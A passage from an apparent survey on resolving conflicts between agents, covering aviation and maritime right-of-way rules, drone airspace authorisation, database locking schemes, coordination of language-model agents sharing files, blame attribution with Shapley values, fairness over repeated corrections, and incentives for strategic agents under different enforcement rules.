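If the other aircraft reports its altitude but has no TCAS II, the equipped aircraft must do all the avoiding. If TCAS and air traffic control give conflicting instructions, pilots must follow TCAS. According to the FAA, safety studies found that TCAS would cause some near collisions but reduce the total by more than 90%.

This kind of tie-break works only if both aircraft use the same one. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, introduces a newer system, ACAS X, as an alternative but keeps it fully interoperable with TCAS version 7.1.

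### Ships

Which ship gives way depends on their relative position, which both crews can see without exchanging messages. When two power-driven ships are crossing, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must give way, and the other is the "stand-on" vessel, as the UK Supreme Court explained in a judgment on a collision. An overtaking ship keeps clear of the one it is overtaking, according to IMO's *COLREG*, a summary by the UN's shipping agency. A power-driven ship also gives way to one that is "not under command", meaning unable to manoeuvre properly, under the US text in OpenJurist's *Conduct of vessels in sight of one another*.

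At the crossing, suppose A comes from the south and B from the east. A must give way because it has B on its right, while B has A on its left. This rule always selects exactly one of two ships on crossing courses, but a rule for pairs does not always rank a larger group. If three ships approach the same point from directions 120 degrees apart, each has another on its right and should give way to it.

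The give-way ship must take "early and substantial action", in the wording of Rule 16 in *Head-on Situation*. The stand-on ship has duties too. CustomsMobile's *Action by stand-on vessel (Rule 17)* reproduces the US version, which has three stages:

1. At first, the stand-on ship must keep its course and speed, so that the other can predict where it will be.
2. It may take avoiding action as soon as it becomes apparent that the other is not taking appropriate action.
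3. It must act once the ships are so close that the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision alone.

The ship with the right of way is thus less free than the top-ranked robot, which can go anywhere. The ship must move predictably while the other vessel has time to give way, and must help avoid a collision once that time has run out. Suppose A should yield at the crossing but is only 15 metres away and needs 20 to stop. An enforcer that strictly followed its ranking would still require A to stop, whereas the maritime rule would require B to act.

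International negotiators intended this balance. The U.S. Coast Guard (1973) explained that the revised rules would let the stand-on ship act somewhat earlier than before, and would require it to act "to avoid" a collision when the give-way ship could no longer do so alone. Acting earlier is also risky, because two late manoeuvres can cancel out. A power-driven stand-on ship that acts early in a crossing should therefore avoid turning left for a ship on its left if circumstances allow, because that ship may be turning right to pass behind it. The give-way ship must keep clear even after the stand-on ship has started to act.

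### Drones

The EU's rules for drones settle most conflicts before take-off. In airspace that a member state designates as "U-space", operators must request permission for each flight from a certified service provider. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) allows the provider to accept a request only if the flight does not overlap in space and time with other authorised flights, subject to the priority rules. Special operations, such as police and medical flights, take priority. Requests with equal priority are handled "first come first served".

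Suppose two ordinary delivery drones, A and B, want the same airspace at ten o'clock, and A's operator files five minutes before B's. The provider accepts A's request and rejects B's, but may offer B another time or route. This rule is easy to check, though it gives operators a reason to file early. Carraminana, Besada and colleagues (2024) argue that it may also limit how well the authorities can balance demand and treat operators fairly. They propose delaying the decision, telling operators their chances in the meantime, and using several priority queues.

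An accepted request gives a drone only a provisional right of way. The provider must keep checking the approval against new airspace restrictions and nearby crewed aircraft, especially those in an emergency, and change or withdraw it if necessary. It can do either during the flight.

If a drone leaves its authorised route, a monitoring service alerts its operator, others flying nearby and air traffic control. This service is optional for member states, whereas flight authorisation and traffic information are mandatory. Everyone who receives traffic information must act to avoid a collision. Unlike the rules for ships, the regulation does not assign give-way and stand-on roles, so the order of filing determines who gets the airspace but not who must change course when something goes wrong.

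There is little experience of how well this works. *EASA proposes U-space Light*, by FLARM, a company that has criticised the authorisation system since 2021, reports that the EU has only one U-space area, and that it is limited. It adds that the EU's aviation safety agency has proposed a simpler category of airspace without mandatory authorisation. Drones there would lose the priority they now get by filing first and would have to resolve more conflicts in the air.

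### When actions arrive one after another

Programs that share data often act at different times, so an enforcer can check each action against the results of earlier ones and block an action that would make the combination unsafe. If the requests for 40 and 60 units reach the power line first, the user who wants only 20 gets nothing. Priority then depends on order of arrival, even though the last action may be the smallest or most useful.

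Blocking whichever program arrives second doesn't work if each program is first to one resource and second to another. Suppose one payment program has locked account X, which gives it exclusive use of X until it finishes, and now needs account Y. A second program has locked Y and needs X. Neither can finish, so neither releases its lock. A monitor can detect this deadlock and cancel one of the programs, but it still has to choose which one.

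In two classic database rules, wait-die and wound-wait, priority between transactions depends on age. A transaction is a group of steps that must take effect together or not at all, and its age is the time since it first started.

| Situation | Wait-die | Wound-wait |
|---|---|---|
| An older transaction needs a lock that a younger one holds | The older one waits | The younger one restarts |
| A younger transaction needs a lock that an older one holds | The younger one restarts | The younger one waits |

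In both wait-die and wound-wait, only the younger transaction ever restarts. Under wait-die, a transaction keeps a lock until it has finished with it, but a younger transaction may restart several times while an older one holds the lock it needs. Under wound-wait, a younger transaction loses its lock as soon as an older one requests it.

Neither rule can produce a deadlock. Under wait-die, transactions wait only for younger ones. If several were waiting in a circle, at least one would be waiting for an older one, which the rule forbids. Wound-wait prevents circles in the same way, because under it transactions wait only for older ones.

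Restarted transactions keep their original age, as *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) specifies for wait-die. This protects them from starvation. As older transactions finish, a restarted transaction eventually becomes the oldest, and no other transaction can then force it to restart. If it received a new age at every restart, it might remain the youngest forever. Raju and colleagues' enforcers protect agents in a similar way, by letting each agent rise in priority as others reach their goals.

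An example in *Two-sided RDMA Striking Back for Disaggregated Memory Databases* (2026) shows how the two rules treat three transactions that request the same record. T1 has the highest priority, then T2, then T3, but they arrive in the order T3, T1, T2.

- Under wait-die, T3 keeps its lock and T1 waits. T2 must restart. Although it outranks T3, it ranks below T1, which is already waiting.
- Under wound-wait, T3 loses its lock to T1, and T2 waits. When T3 tries again, it must wait for T2.

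T2 therefore restarts under one rule, and T3 under the other. Restarting is possible because a database can undo unfinished work. A vehicle in the middle of a crossing cannot go back, so a physical system could use wound-wait only before the lower-ranked agent has committed to its action.

### Language-model agents that share files and tools

AI agents based on language models often work on the same files or servers. An agent may spend minutes thinking between reading something and changing it, and another agent can change it in the meantime. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many apparent communication failures between such agents are really conflicts of this kind, and that existing systems often don't specify rules for them.

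Without a rule, the agent that saves first often loses its work. If two agents read the same file and each saves a changed version, the second version replaces the first without warning. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) reports that three popular frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, have no rules about which agent may change shared information. In a small test where four agents wrote to the same entry, work disappeared this way in all 20 trials.

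Some projects prevent conflicts by having agents claim tasks. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that claimed tasks by creating files. If two tried to claim the same task, the second had to choose another. This worked while there were many separate tasks. When the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, and each fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini solved this by giving the agents different files to work on instead of ranking them.

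Leaving agents to work out who goes first can produce the opposite problem. In *DPBench* (2026), a test in which language-model agents compete for shared resources, the agents tended to wait by default. They can all yield to each other and make no progress, like the two vehicles under the most cautious permitted sets.

Several recent systems correct the agent whose information is out of date. Khan's system, S-Bus, records what each agent reads and rejects its work if any of that has since changed. In one example, two agents read a description of a database, and a third then changes the description. Because the third agent saved first, S-Bus rejects the other two agents' work when they try to save it, even though they haven't edited anyone else's files. They must read the new description and try again.

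Under this rule, an agent with a long task is more likely to have its work rejected, because others have more time to change what it has read. STORM, the system in Liu, Chen and colleagues' *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), also rejects work based on outdated files, but then briefly reserves the file for the rejected agent. This stops two agents from repeatedly invalidating each other's work.

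With four programming agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6, STORM passed 82.5% of tests on average across the projects in a coding benchmark. The average was 63.8% for agents that worked on separate copies and merged them later, and 66.4% for a single agent. With two other models, STORM also scored higher than agents working on separate copies, but slightly lower than a single agent on this measure. The comparison supports catching conflicts early, but it does not isolate the effect of the reservation.

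Correcting the outdated agent does not help if the agents disagree about the content. When several of Khan's agents wrote one shared text, S-Bus preserved every contribution, and all the resulting texts contradicted themselves, compared with 85.6% without S-Bus.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) ranks transactions explicitly, giving each a number that sets its place in the order. If an earlier transaction changes something that a later one has read while the later one is waiting to finish, the later one must abort and try again.

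*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a rank when it starts, and the final result should be the same as if the agents had run one after another in rank order. If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has read, CoAgent notifies the later one, but it never notifies an agent of changes made by those ranked after it. The notified agent decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work.

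The researchers use an example with two agents to show why the order is necessary. One agent sets x to half of y, and the other sets y to half of x. Suppose both numbers start at 8 and both agents act at once, so both numbers become 4. If each agent must respond whenever the other's number changes, they keep halving the numbers forever, to 2, 1, ½ and so on. If the first agent outranks the second, x stays at 4, and the second agent changes y to 2 and stops.

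In one experiment, agent A repaired faulty software on a running group of servers. Agent B created a test copy of one service, but B had read the faulty version before A repaired it.

| Method | Time | Result | What happened to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | correct | no conflict |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | wrong | it kept the faulty version |
| Locks | 53.1 s | correct | it restarted after a deadlock |
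| Check at the end, then retry | 63.7 s | correct | it redid all its work |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | correct | it changed one setting |

All three methods that resolved the conflict corrected B, but for different reasons. CoAgent corrected B because B had the later rank, and the final check did so because A had finished first. With locks, a deadlock detector "picks a victim". The paper gives no criterion for picking the victim or for assigning CoAgent's ranks.

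Over ten pairs of tasks, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another, whereas locks saved almost no time and checking at the end was slower. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. CoAgent's weakness is that it relies on the later-ranked agent to recognise when it must yield, and in five of 100 trials that agent misjudged whether a change affected its task. The researchers built the conflicts themselves, and each involved only two agents, so the results do not show how much repair work would fall to the last of 20 agents.

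Few of these systems rank agents explicitly, and none gives priority to the more urgent task. Most correct whichever agent is late or out of date. Those that do rank agents also have to deal with actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or making a payment. Atomix holds such actions back until the transaction is final. In a test with 1,000 emails, it blocked all 500 that should not have gone out and released the 500 that should. CoAgent makes an agent wait until every agent ahead of it has finished, so an agent with a single email to send may have to wait hours for a slow agent ranked ahead of it.

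## Fault and fairness over repeated conflicts

A fixed ranking can hold back an agent that did nothing to create the danger. Correcting whoever caused the danger may seem fairer, and courts try to do this after an accident. Because an enforcer acts before the harm, it has to judge who would have caused the harm if nobody had intervened.

### Who caused the danger

Under the standard legal test, an agent's action is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If both vehicles at the crossing go, each is a cause of the collision, because it would not have happened if either had waited. On the power line, removing any one of the requests for 20, 40 and 60 units would end the overload, so all three users are causes, including the one that requested only 20.

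The test can also find no cause at all. If the line's capacity falls to 50, the remaining users want at least 60 whichever one drops out, so no single request makes the difference. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, handle such cases by giving each cause a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the agent's own action. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six who voted for the winner has a degree of 1. On the line with a capacity of 50, one other user would have to drop out first, so each user has a degree of 1/2.

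This measure has some support as a description of how people judge. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports an experiment on responsibility within groups in which the measure predicted participants' answers more accurately than a simple counterfactual model did. It is less useful as a rule for choosing whom to correct, because both vehicles at the crossing have a degree of 1, and so do all three users when the capacity is 100.

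Chockler and Halpern recognised that their measure of responsibility ignores how much each agent did. In their example, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can hold only 999. They give both people a degree of responsibility of 1/2, although under their definition it should be 1, since removing either pile would have saved the porch. They suggest weighting people by how much they dumped. But both people would still have a degree of 1, because the weights matter only when someone else's action would have to change before a person's own action could make a difference.

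### Dividing blame with the Shapley value

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a shared gain or cost, can take account of size. A user's Shapley share is the average overload it adds when the users join the power line one at a time, taken over all possible orders. When the capacity is 100, only the last user to join adds any overload, and it always adds 20 units. Each user is last in two of the six orders, so each is responsible for a third of the overload, or 6⅔ units.

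| Line capacity | Safety deficit | Degrees of responsibility of the 20, 40 and 60 users | Their Shapley shares of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 1, 1, 1 | 6⅔, 6⅔, 6⅔ |
| 70 | 50 | ½, ½, 1 | 8⅓, 18⅓, 23⅓ |
| 50 | 70 | ½, ½, ½ | 11⅔, 21⅔, 36⅔ |

The Shapley value assigns more of a large overload to the larger users. When the overload is small and the enforcer has the most freedom to choose, the shares are equal, as they are under the smallest-total-change rule, which does not depend on blame.

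Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use the Shapley value to divide blame when no individual's action seems to have made a difference. In their example, 100 fishermen share a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish, so each can say that holding back would have changed nothing. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assess the blame of the whole group first, allowing for how hard it would have been to coordinate, and then divide it among the members. They require that the shares add up to the group's blame, that agents' names make no difference, and that an agent's share never fall when that agent contributes more to the blame of every group. Only the Shapley value meets all three conditions.

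An agent's share of the blame under the Shapley value can rise when it behaves better. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) showed this with two agents controlling one figure on a grid. The first agent steered, and the second could override it for a penalty. The second used a model of the first's habits to decide when to override. It performed best when that model was accurate, but its share of the blame was not lowest then.

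They also prove that no method can simultaneously divide all the blame, treat equal contributors equally, spare agents that contributed nothing, and never blame an agent more for performing better. Their own method mainly gives up the first property, leaving some of the blame unassigned. That is acceptable in a report on a team's performance, but an enforcer must cover the whole safety deficit, so if it divides corrections by blame, it has to give up one of the other properties.

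### Entitlement has to break the tie

Two agents can contribute equally to a danger even though only one is at fault. If A has a green light at a crossing and B has a red one, both would cause the collision, but only B would be at fault. The enforcer therefore needs a norm about who was entitled to act, because causation alone does not determine fault.

On the power line, contracts could supply the norm. If the users have paid for 20, 40 and 40 units, only the largest user exceeds its contract, and its excess of 20 is exactly the deficit. If the contracts are for 30, 30 and 40 units, the middle user exceeds its contract by 10 and the largest by 20. The enforcer has to cut only 20, because the smallest user leaves 10 of its units unused. The contracts then exempt the smallest user from the cut but do not determine how to divide it between the other two.

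A norm can also make one agent more to blame than the other by changing what each could expect. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before acting. Suppose B has a stop sign, so A thinks there is only a 10% chance that B will go, while B thinks there is a 90% chance that A will. If both go, A's blame is 0.1 and B's is 0.9. Without the sign, they would have no reason to expect different things, so their blame would again be equal. Courts may also consider what an agent should have believed, so B would not escape blame by failing to look.

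Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, show how far a formal account can get without norms. They model an interaction as a game in which the agents may not see everything the others do, and define three kinds of responsibility for a group:

- **Forward:** the group could have guaranteed from the start that the harm would not happen.
- **Strategic:** as events unfolded, the group reached a point where it could have guaranteed this, given what it knew.
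- **Causal:** the group could have prevented the harm if everyone else had kept to the same strategy. This is the but-for test.

In each case, they count only groups that have no unnecessary members, and then use the Shapley value to divide responsibility among individuals.

The three kinds of responsibility can give different answers. In one of their examples, three accident victims need help and four bystanders arrive one after another, each able to help one victim. Only the first and third bystanders help. All four have equal forward responsibility, but the fourth has all the strategic responsibility because only it knew that the last victim's life depended on its choice. The second could still hope that others would help.

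Knowledge and timing are still not enough to decide who is at fault at the crossing. Suppose A enters first, in plain view, and B then hits A. Most people would blame B, but this account gives each vehicle half the strategic responsibility, because each had a moment when waiting would have guaranteed safety. The account has no rule that the first to enter may continue, because Baier and colleagues deliberately leave norms out. Its shares are also slow to compute for large teams, since 20 agents can form more than a million groups.

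Under other definitions, nobody may be responsible. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a "responsibility gap", in which a group breaks a rule but none of its members is individually responsible. In its example of two factories that each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, three combinations of their choices fall into this gap. An enforcer that corrected only responsible individuals would have nobody to correct in these cases. More recent work, such as *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), extends the analysis to agents that act partly at random. It still measures responsibility by how the outcome would change if an agent had acted differently, so it too needs a separate norm to determine who had the right to go.

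### The agent that can avoid the harm most cheaply

Law and economics offers a way to break the tie without deciding who was at fault. It puts the burden on the party that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, often called the cheapest cost avoider. Shields that assign a cost to each correction apply the same idea, as does Autenrieb and Spiller's auction between robots.

Cost can also enter the definition of blame. Friedenberg and Halpern build on an earlier formula by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner:

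blame = effect on the risk × (N − extra cost of acting otherwise) / N

N is a number greater than any of the costs, and a smaller N makes cost matter more. Suppose stopping costs A 1 unit and B 3 units. If each vehicle is certain that the other will go, its own choice determines whether they collide, so its effect on the risk is 1. With N at 10, A's blame is 0.9 and B's is 0.7. With N at 100, the figures are 0.99 and 0.97, so A is still blamed more, but the difference falls from 0.2 to 0.02.

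The effect persists when they assess groups. In their example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone agrees should pass, but five members vote no. Two of those five have the same beliefs about the other members, but changing their votes would have cost one 2,000 units and the other 500. The first member's degree of blame is 0.073 and the second's is 0.120.

The cheapest-avoider rule keeps the total burden low, but it can penalise an agent for being easy to correct. A careful driver with good brakes can stop more easily than a reckless one with bad brakes, so the careful driver would have to give way every time. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that the law may consider how far each party departed from a legal norm, but leave this to future work.

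American tort law sometimes separates who pays first from who should bear the cost in the end. As Chockler and Halpern explain, if two people break a $100 bottle and one of them has no money, the owner can recover the full amount from the other. Friedenberg and Halpern add that the person who pays can then try to recover some of it from the other person who broke the bottle. An enforcer could similarly correct whichever agent can still stop, then even out the burden later, for example with credits that count past burdens in later conflicts.

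### Four ways to share 12 corrections

If neither agent is at fault, the enforcer can share the burden over repeated conflicts, but it first has to decide what to share equally. Suppose two agents meet in 12 conflicts. Agent 1 is a slow lorry carrying gravel, and each correction delays it by two minutes and causes a loss of 1 unit. Agent 2 is a van carrying hot meals, and each correction delays it by only one minute but causes a loss of 3 units.

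| Rule | Corrections of agents 1 and 2 | Costs to agents 1 and 2 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct the cheaper agent | 12 and 0 | 12 and 0 | 12 |
| Equalise cost | 9 and 3 | 9 and 9 | 18 |
| Equalise the number of corrections | 6 and 6 | 6 and 18 | 24 |
| Equalise delay | 4 and 8 | 4 and 24 | 28 |

Alternating between the agents costs the van three times as much as the lorry, even though it corrects them equally often. The enforcer can alternate without knowing any costs. Equalising cost divides the cost more evenly and gives a lower total than alternating, but that total is still 6 units higher than if the enforcer always corrected the lorry. Equalising delay produces the highest total because each minute of delay costs more for the van than for the lorry.

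Another option is to protect the worst-off agent by making the largest individual cost as small as possible. In this example, the result is the same as equalising cost, 9 units each. The two rules differ when no division of the corrections equalises cost. If the van can never stop in time, the lorry has to accept all 12 corrections. Strict equality, unlike protecting the worst-off agent, would then require the enforcer to impose 12 units of cost on the van as well, which would help nobody.

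Sharing the burden equally makes less sense when one agent keeps causing conflicts by breaking the rules. If the van ran a red light in all 12 conflicts, an equal split would still make the lorry bear half the burden. One solution is to exclude a correction from the fairness record when the corrected agent had no right to act.

### How evenly planners spread delay

*FairFly* (Kurtz and Abbas, 2020) builds fairness into route planning when it chooses flight times for groups of drones before take-off. Its first rule aims to set every drone's flight time the same fraction of the way between the shortest and longest times that its mission might allow. For example, a drone that could take anywhere from 2 to 10 steps and takes 6 is halfway along its range. The second rule also favours short flights, and the third gives some drones extra weight, which their operators could negotiate or pay for.

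They compared the rules on five simulated drones with different deadlines.

| Rule | Steps taken by drones 1 to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fractions | 10, 8, 5, 6, 7 | 36 |
| Equal fractions, with short flights favoured | 9, 7, 5, 6, 6 | 33 |
| The same, with drones 1 and 2 weighted ten times as heavily | 7, 6, 5, 6, 7 | 31 |

The first rule made every drone take the longest time its deadline allowed. This was perfectly equal, but the second rule made three of the five drones faster and none slower. Giving two drones preference lengthened only the fifth drone's flight, by one step, and produced the lowest total flight time. The search does not always find the best solution under a given rule, so better flight times may be possible.

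Kurtz and Abbas also tested the first two rules on groups of 5, 10, 15 and 20 drones, with 20 sets of starting positions for each size. The new planner's plans were fairer than a standard planner's, but only by the measures it was designed to improve. Its plans also had slightly smaller safety margins on average. The first calculation after take-off was about 50% faster, because the planner no longer had to plan every flight for as long as the longest mission.

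Delay is easier to compare between agents if the measure allows for the length of each journey. *Counterfactual Fairness Filter for Fair-Delay Multi-Robot Navigation* (Asano, Yonetani and colleagues, 2023) defines a robot's delay as its travel time minus the time it would have needed alone. As it travels, each robot keeps a "patience" score, an estimate of how much it has lost by accommodating others. Nearby robots exchange scores, and a learned filter on each robot decides whether it moves or waits. In general, the filter learns to make a robot wait when the robots around it have higher scores and would benefit from going first.

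In one test, 12 simulated robots started in the corners of a map with 25 obstacles and had to cross to the opposite corners. The researchers trained each method five times and tested it on 100 new tasks each time. The variance measures how unevenly the delays were distributed.

| Method | Tasks completed | Average delay | Longest delay | Variance of delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness filter | 77.6% | 25.2 | 39.6 | 133.9 |
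| Fixed scores instead of patience | 62.8% | 16.4 | 30.9 | 86.4 |
| Earlier fairness method (FEN) | 29.6% | 15.6 | 28.0 | 73.9 |
| Patience-based filter | 86.4% | 19.5 | 31.0 | 74.6 |

The delay figures include only tasks in which every robot arrived without a collision. FEN's delays look slightly more equal than the new filter's, but FEN completed about a third as many tasks, and probably the easier ones. Comparing the new filter with no filter is more informative, because the filter completed more tasks and still spread the delays more evenly. That gain depends on the setting, however, and with 16 robots starting at random positions among 25 obstacles, the variance in delay was slightly higher with the filter (22.0) than without it (20.9).

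A planner can also prevent some of the inequality by choosing who goes where. In *Cooperation and fairness in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Aloor, Nayak and colleagues trained agents to divide up goals so that they travelled more equal distances. Compared with a model trained on the most efficient assignments, fairness improved by 21% on average and efficiency fell by 7%. Fairness here is measured by how little the distances vary relative to their average, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

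Demanding too much equality can leave a planner without a solution. *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* (2026) tests several definitions of fairness, including one that protects the worst-off agent and one that limits how much agents may envy each other. When the researchers allowed more envy, their algorithm found solutions more often. A strict fairness rule therefore needs a fallback, because the enforcer must keep the agents safe even when no plan is fair enough.

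### What the enforcer has to remember

Asano and colleagues equalise delays within a single journey. A robot that had the longest delay yesterday starts today with no patience score, so it could have the longest delay every day. To prevent this, the enforcer would have to keep records between journeys.

In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) argue that fairness usually depends on the history of decisions, not only on the present situation, and that it may matter along the way as well as at the end. In the example of the 12 conflicts, the enforcer could equalise the burden by correcting the lorry nine times and then the van three times. But if the van leaves the area after the ninth conflict, the lorry has borne the whole burden. If the enforcer instead repeatedly corrects the lorry three times and then the van once, their burdens are equal after every fourth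 conflict and never differ by more than 3 units.

With two agents, the enforcer needs to store only the difference between their costs. With more agents, it needs to store a total for each one, and these totals may keep growing, which multiplies the states in a shield's model. A fair shield that stores only which agent it corrected last needs far fewer states, but it cannot equalise costs that differ from one conflict to the next. The rotating priority in Raju and colleagues' enforcers has a similar limitation, because it records which agents have reached a goal but not how much each one lost on the way.

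*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving old burdens less weight, which keeps the memory bounded however long the system runs. For example, the enforcer could reduce each agent's total by 10% before adding the burden of a new conflict. If no correction adds more than 3 units, no total can exceed 30. Without discounting, a total could reach 3,000 after 1,000 conflicts. The drawback is that real losses gradually fade from the totals. A correction from ten conflicts ago counts for about a third of its original weight, and one from 50 conflicts ago for less than 1%.

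### Fairness to machines or to their operators

The enforcer also has to decide whether to keep a record for each drone or for each operator. Kurtz and Abbas argue for fairness between operators, and warn that without a clear mechanism to protect them, smaller firms may avoid using drones. But their formulas compare individual drones, so a firm with 15 drones counts 15 times.

The choice can reverse who bears the burden. Suppose firm X has 12 drones and firm Y has one, which meets each of X's drones once. The enforcer corrects the drone with fewer past corrections, or Y's drone in a tie. Y's drone gives way in the first conflict. After that, each of X's other 11 drones arrives with no past corrections and gives way.

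| Record kept for | Corrections of firm X | Corrections of firm Y | Most corrections of any one drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each drone | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Each firm | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If corrections are recorded per drone, no drone gives way more than once, but X's fleet gives way in 11 of the 12 conflicts. If they are recorded per firm, each firm gives way six times, but all six of Y's corrections fall on its only drone. Counting corrections as a share of conflicts explains much of the difference between Y's drone and X's drones. Y's drone was in all 12 conflicts and gave way in half of them, while each of X's drones was in only one.

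A machine loses nothing by waiting, so the record should track whoever is harmed by the delay. If delays cost a delivery firm money in fuel and lost business, it makes sense to keep one record for the firm and adjust it for the number of conflicts. But Asano and colleagues begin with a customer whose meal is the only one to arrive late. That customer may order only once, so a correction in the firm's favour next week would not compensate them. To be fair to customers, the enforcer has to limit the delay of each delivery, even if the firms' totals are already equal.

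## What each rule rewards in a strategic agent

Agents can distort a record of past corrections. If the enforcer favours whoever has given way most often, an agent can ask to cross when it has no need to, lose little when the enforcer stops it, and claim priority later when it is in a hurry. Such an agent is strategic, meaning that it chooses its requests, reports or bids with their effect on the enforcer in mind. Strategic agents can gain under most rules for choosing whom to correct.

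### The crossing as a game

Suppose each vehicle gets 1 for going, gets 0 for waiting, and loses 9 in a crash. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −9, −9 | 1, 0 |
| A waits | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

A joint action is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing only its own action. If A goes and B waits, that is an equilibrium, because A has its best outcome and B would crash if it went. The same is true with the roles reversed. Both remain equilibria if the vehicles treat the safety rule as a shared constraint that they may never break, since each may then go only if the other waits. Self-interest therefore doesn't settle which vehicle should wait, and neither does the safety rule. A vehicle can also gain by committing first, because if B can see that A is too fast to stop, B's best choice is to wait.

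If neither vehicle can commit and nothing distinguishes them, the natural prediction is that each goes with the same probability, q. Going then has an average payoff of

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−9) = 1 − 10q

Waiting always gives a reward of 0. Going is better than waiting when the other vehicle goes with probability below 0.1 and worse when that probability is above 0.1, so in equilibrium each vehicle goes with probability 0.1. They crash in 1% of meetings and both wait in 81%.

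If an enforcer stops one vehicle at random whenever both try to go, and imposes no penalty, each still has an even chance of crossing when both go. The expected payoff from going is then 1 − q/2, which is always more than 0. Both vehicles therefore go every time, and the enforcer has to stop one of them at every meeting.

Economists use the term moral hazard for this tendency of people to take less care when something protects them from the consequences. In this example the vehicles benefit, because one of them now crosses at every meeting and their average payoff rises from 0 to 0.5. But they depend entirely on the enforcer to prevent crashes. If it fails in 3% of conflicts, a vehicle that goes when the other goes still gets about 0.2 on average, so both keep going every time. They then crash in 3% of meetings, three times as often as with no enforcer. With these payoffs, an enforcer has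 to work in more than 99% of conflicts to reduce crashes at all.

The designer can restore some caution by making the stopped vehicle lose an amount c, much as ElSayed-Aly and colleagues penalise a corrected agent. Going then pays 1 − q(1 + c)/2. If c is 1 or less, the vehicles still have no reason to wait. If c is larger, the equilibrium probability is

q = 2 / (1 + c)

| Penalty c | Probability that each vehicle tries to go | Meetings that need a correction | Meetings in which both wait |
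|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 25% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.2 | 4% | 64% |
| 19 | 0.1 | 1% | 81% |

A penalty of 19 makes the vehicles as careful as they were with no enforcer, because an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 19 is worth −9 on average, the same as a crash. It also brings back all the wasted turns. The designer must choose between frequent corrections and a crossing that is often empty, unless the vehicles can agree who goes first.

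If the enforcer always stops B, A gets 1 by going, no matter what B does. A never needs to yield, and its owner has no reason to pay for sensors that would detect B.

Di, Chen and Talley (2019), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, modelled moral hazard on roads that people share with autonomous vehicles. The manufacturer chooses how careful its vehicles are, and human drivers respond. In their main simulation, the manufacturer makes its vehicles more careful as their share of traffic rises to about 70%, and people take less care around them than around each other, but total crashes still fall. When autonomous vehicles have separate lanes, the manufacturer no longer has to worry about collisions with human drivers, so it makes its vehicles less careful. The crash rate is then higher than in mixed traffic until autonomous vehicles make up about 60% of traffic.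 The researchers chose the cost functions behind these results, so the model shows that moral hazard and safer roads can coexist, but gives little evidence of the size of either effect.

### Asking for more than one needs

On the power line, an agent can influence the correction by exaggerating its request. Suppose the three users want 20, 40 and 60 units and have no use for more, and the line still carries 100.

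| Rule | Allocation if all are honest | Largest user's false request | Resulting allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 13⅓, 33⅓, 53⅓ | 70 | 10, 30, 60 |
| Proportional cuts | 16⅔, 33⅓, 50 | 90 | 13⅓, 26⅔, 60 |
| Uniform rule | 20, 40, 40 | 70 or 90 | 20, 40, 40 |

The smallest-total-squared-change rule produces equal cuts here. To get all it wants, the largest user has to ask for 70 under equal cuts and 90 under proportional cuts. In both cases, the other two users together lose what it gains.

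The uniform rule trims the largest requests to a common ceiling, which the enforcer sets so that the total just fits. Here the ceiling is 40. The largest user still gets 40 if it requests more, and gets less power if it requests less. The other two already receive everything they want, so nobody can gain by lying.

False requests can also trigger corrections when there is no danger. Suppose the middle user is switched off, so the other two want only 80 units between them. If the largest user still asks for 90, the requests total 110. An enforcer that cuts proportionally reduces the smallest user to about 18 units and grants the largest about 82, although the largest uses only 60.

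If everyone exaggerates, the effects can cancel out. Suppose no user may request more than 100 units. Under proportional cuts, the requests can settle at 50, 100 and 100, which gives the users 20, 40 and 40. This is the same allocation as under the uniform rule, but the operator sees requests for 250 units and can no longer tell that the real shortage is only 20.

Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, proved that the uniform rule is the only one with all three of these properties:

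- Efficiency: when the agents want more than there is, nobody receives more than they want. When they want less, nobody receives less.
- Anonymity: the agents' names make no difference.
- Strategy-proofness: no agent can do better by misreporting its preferences, whatever the others report.

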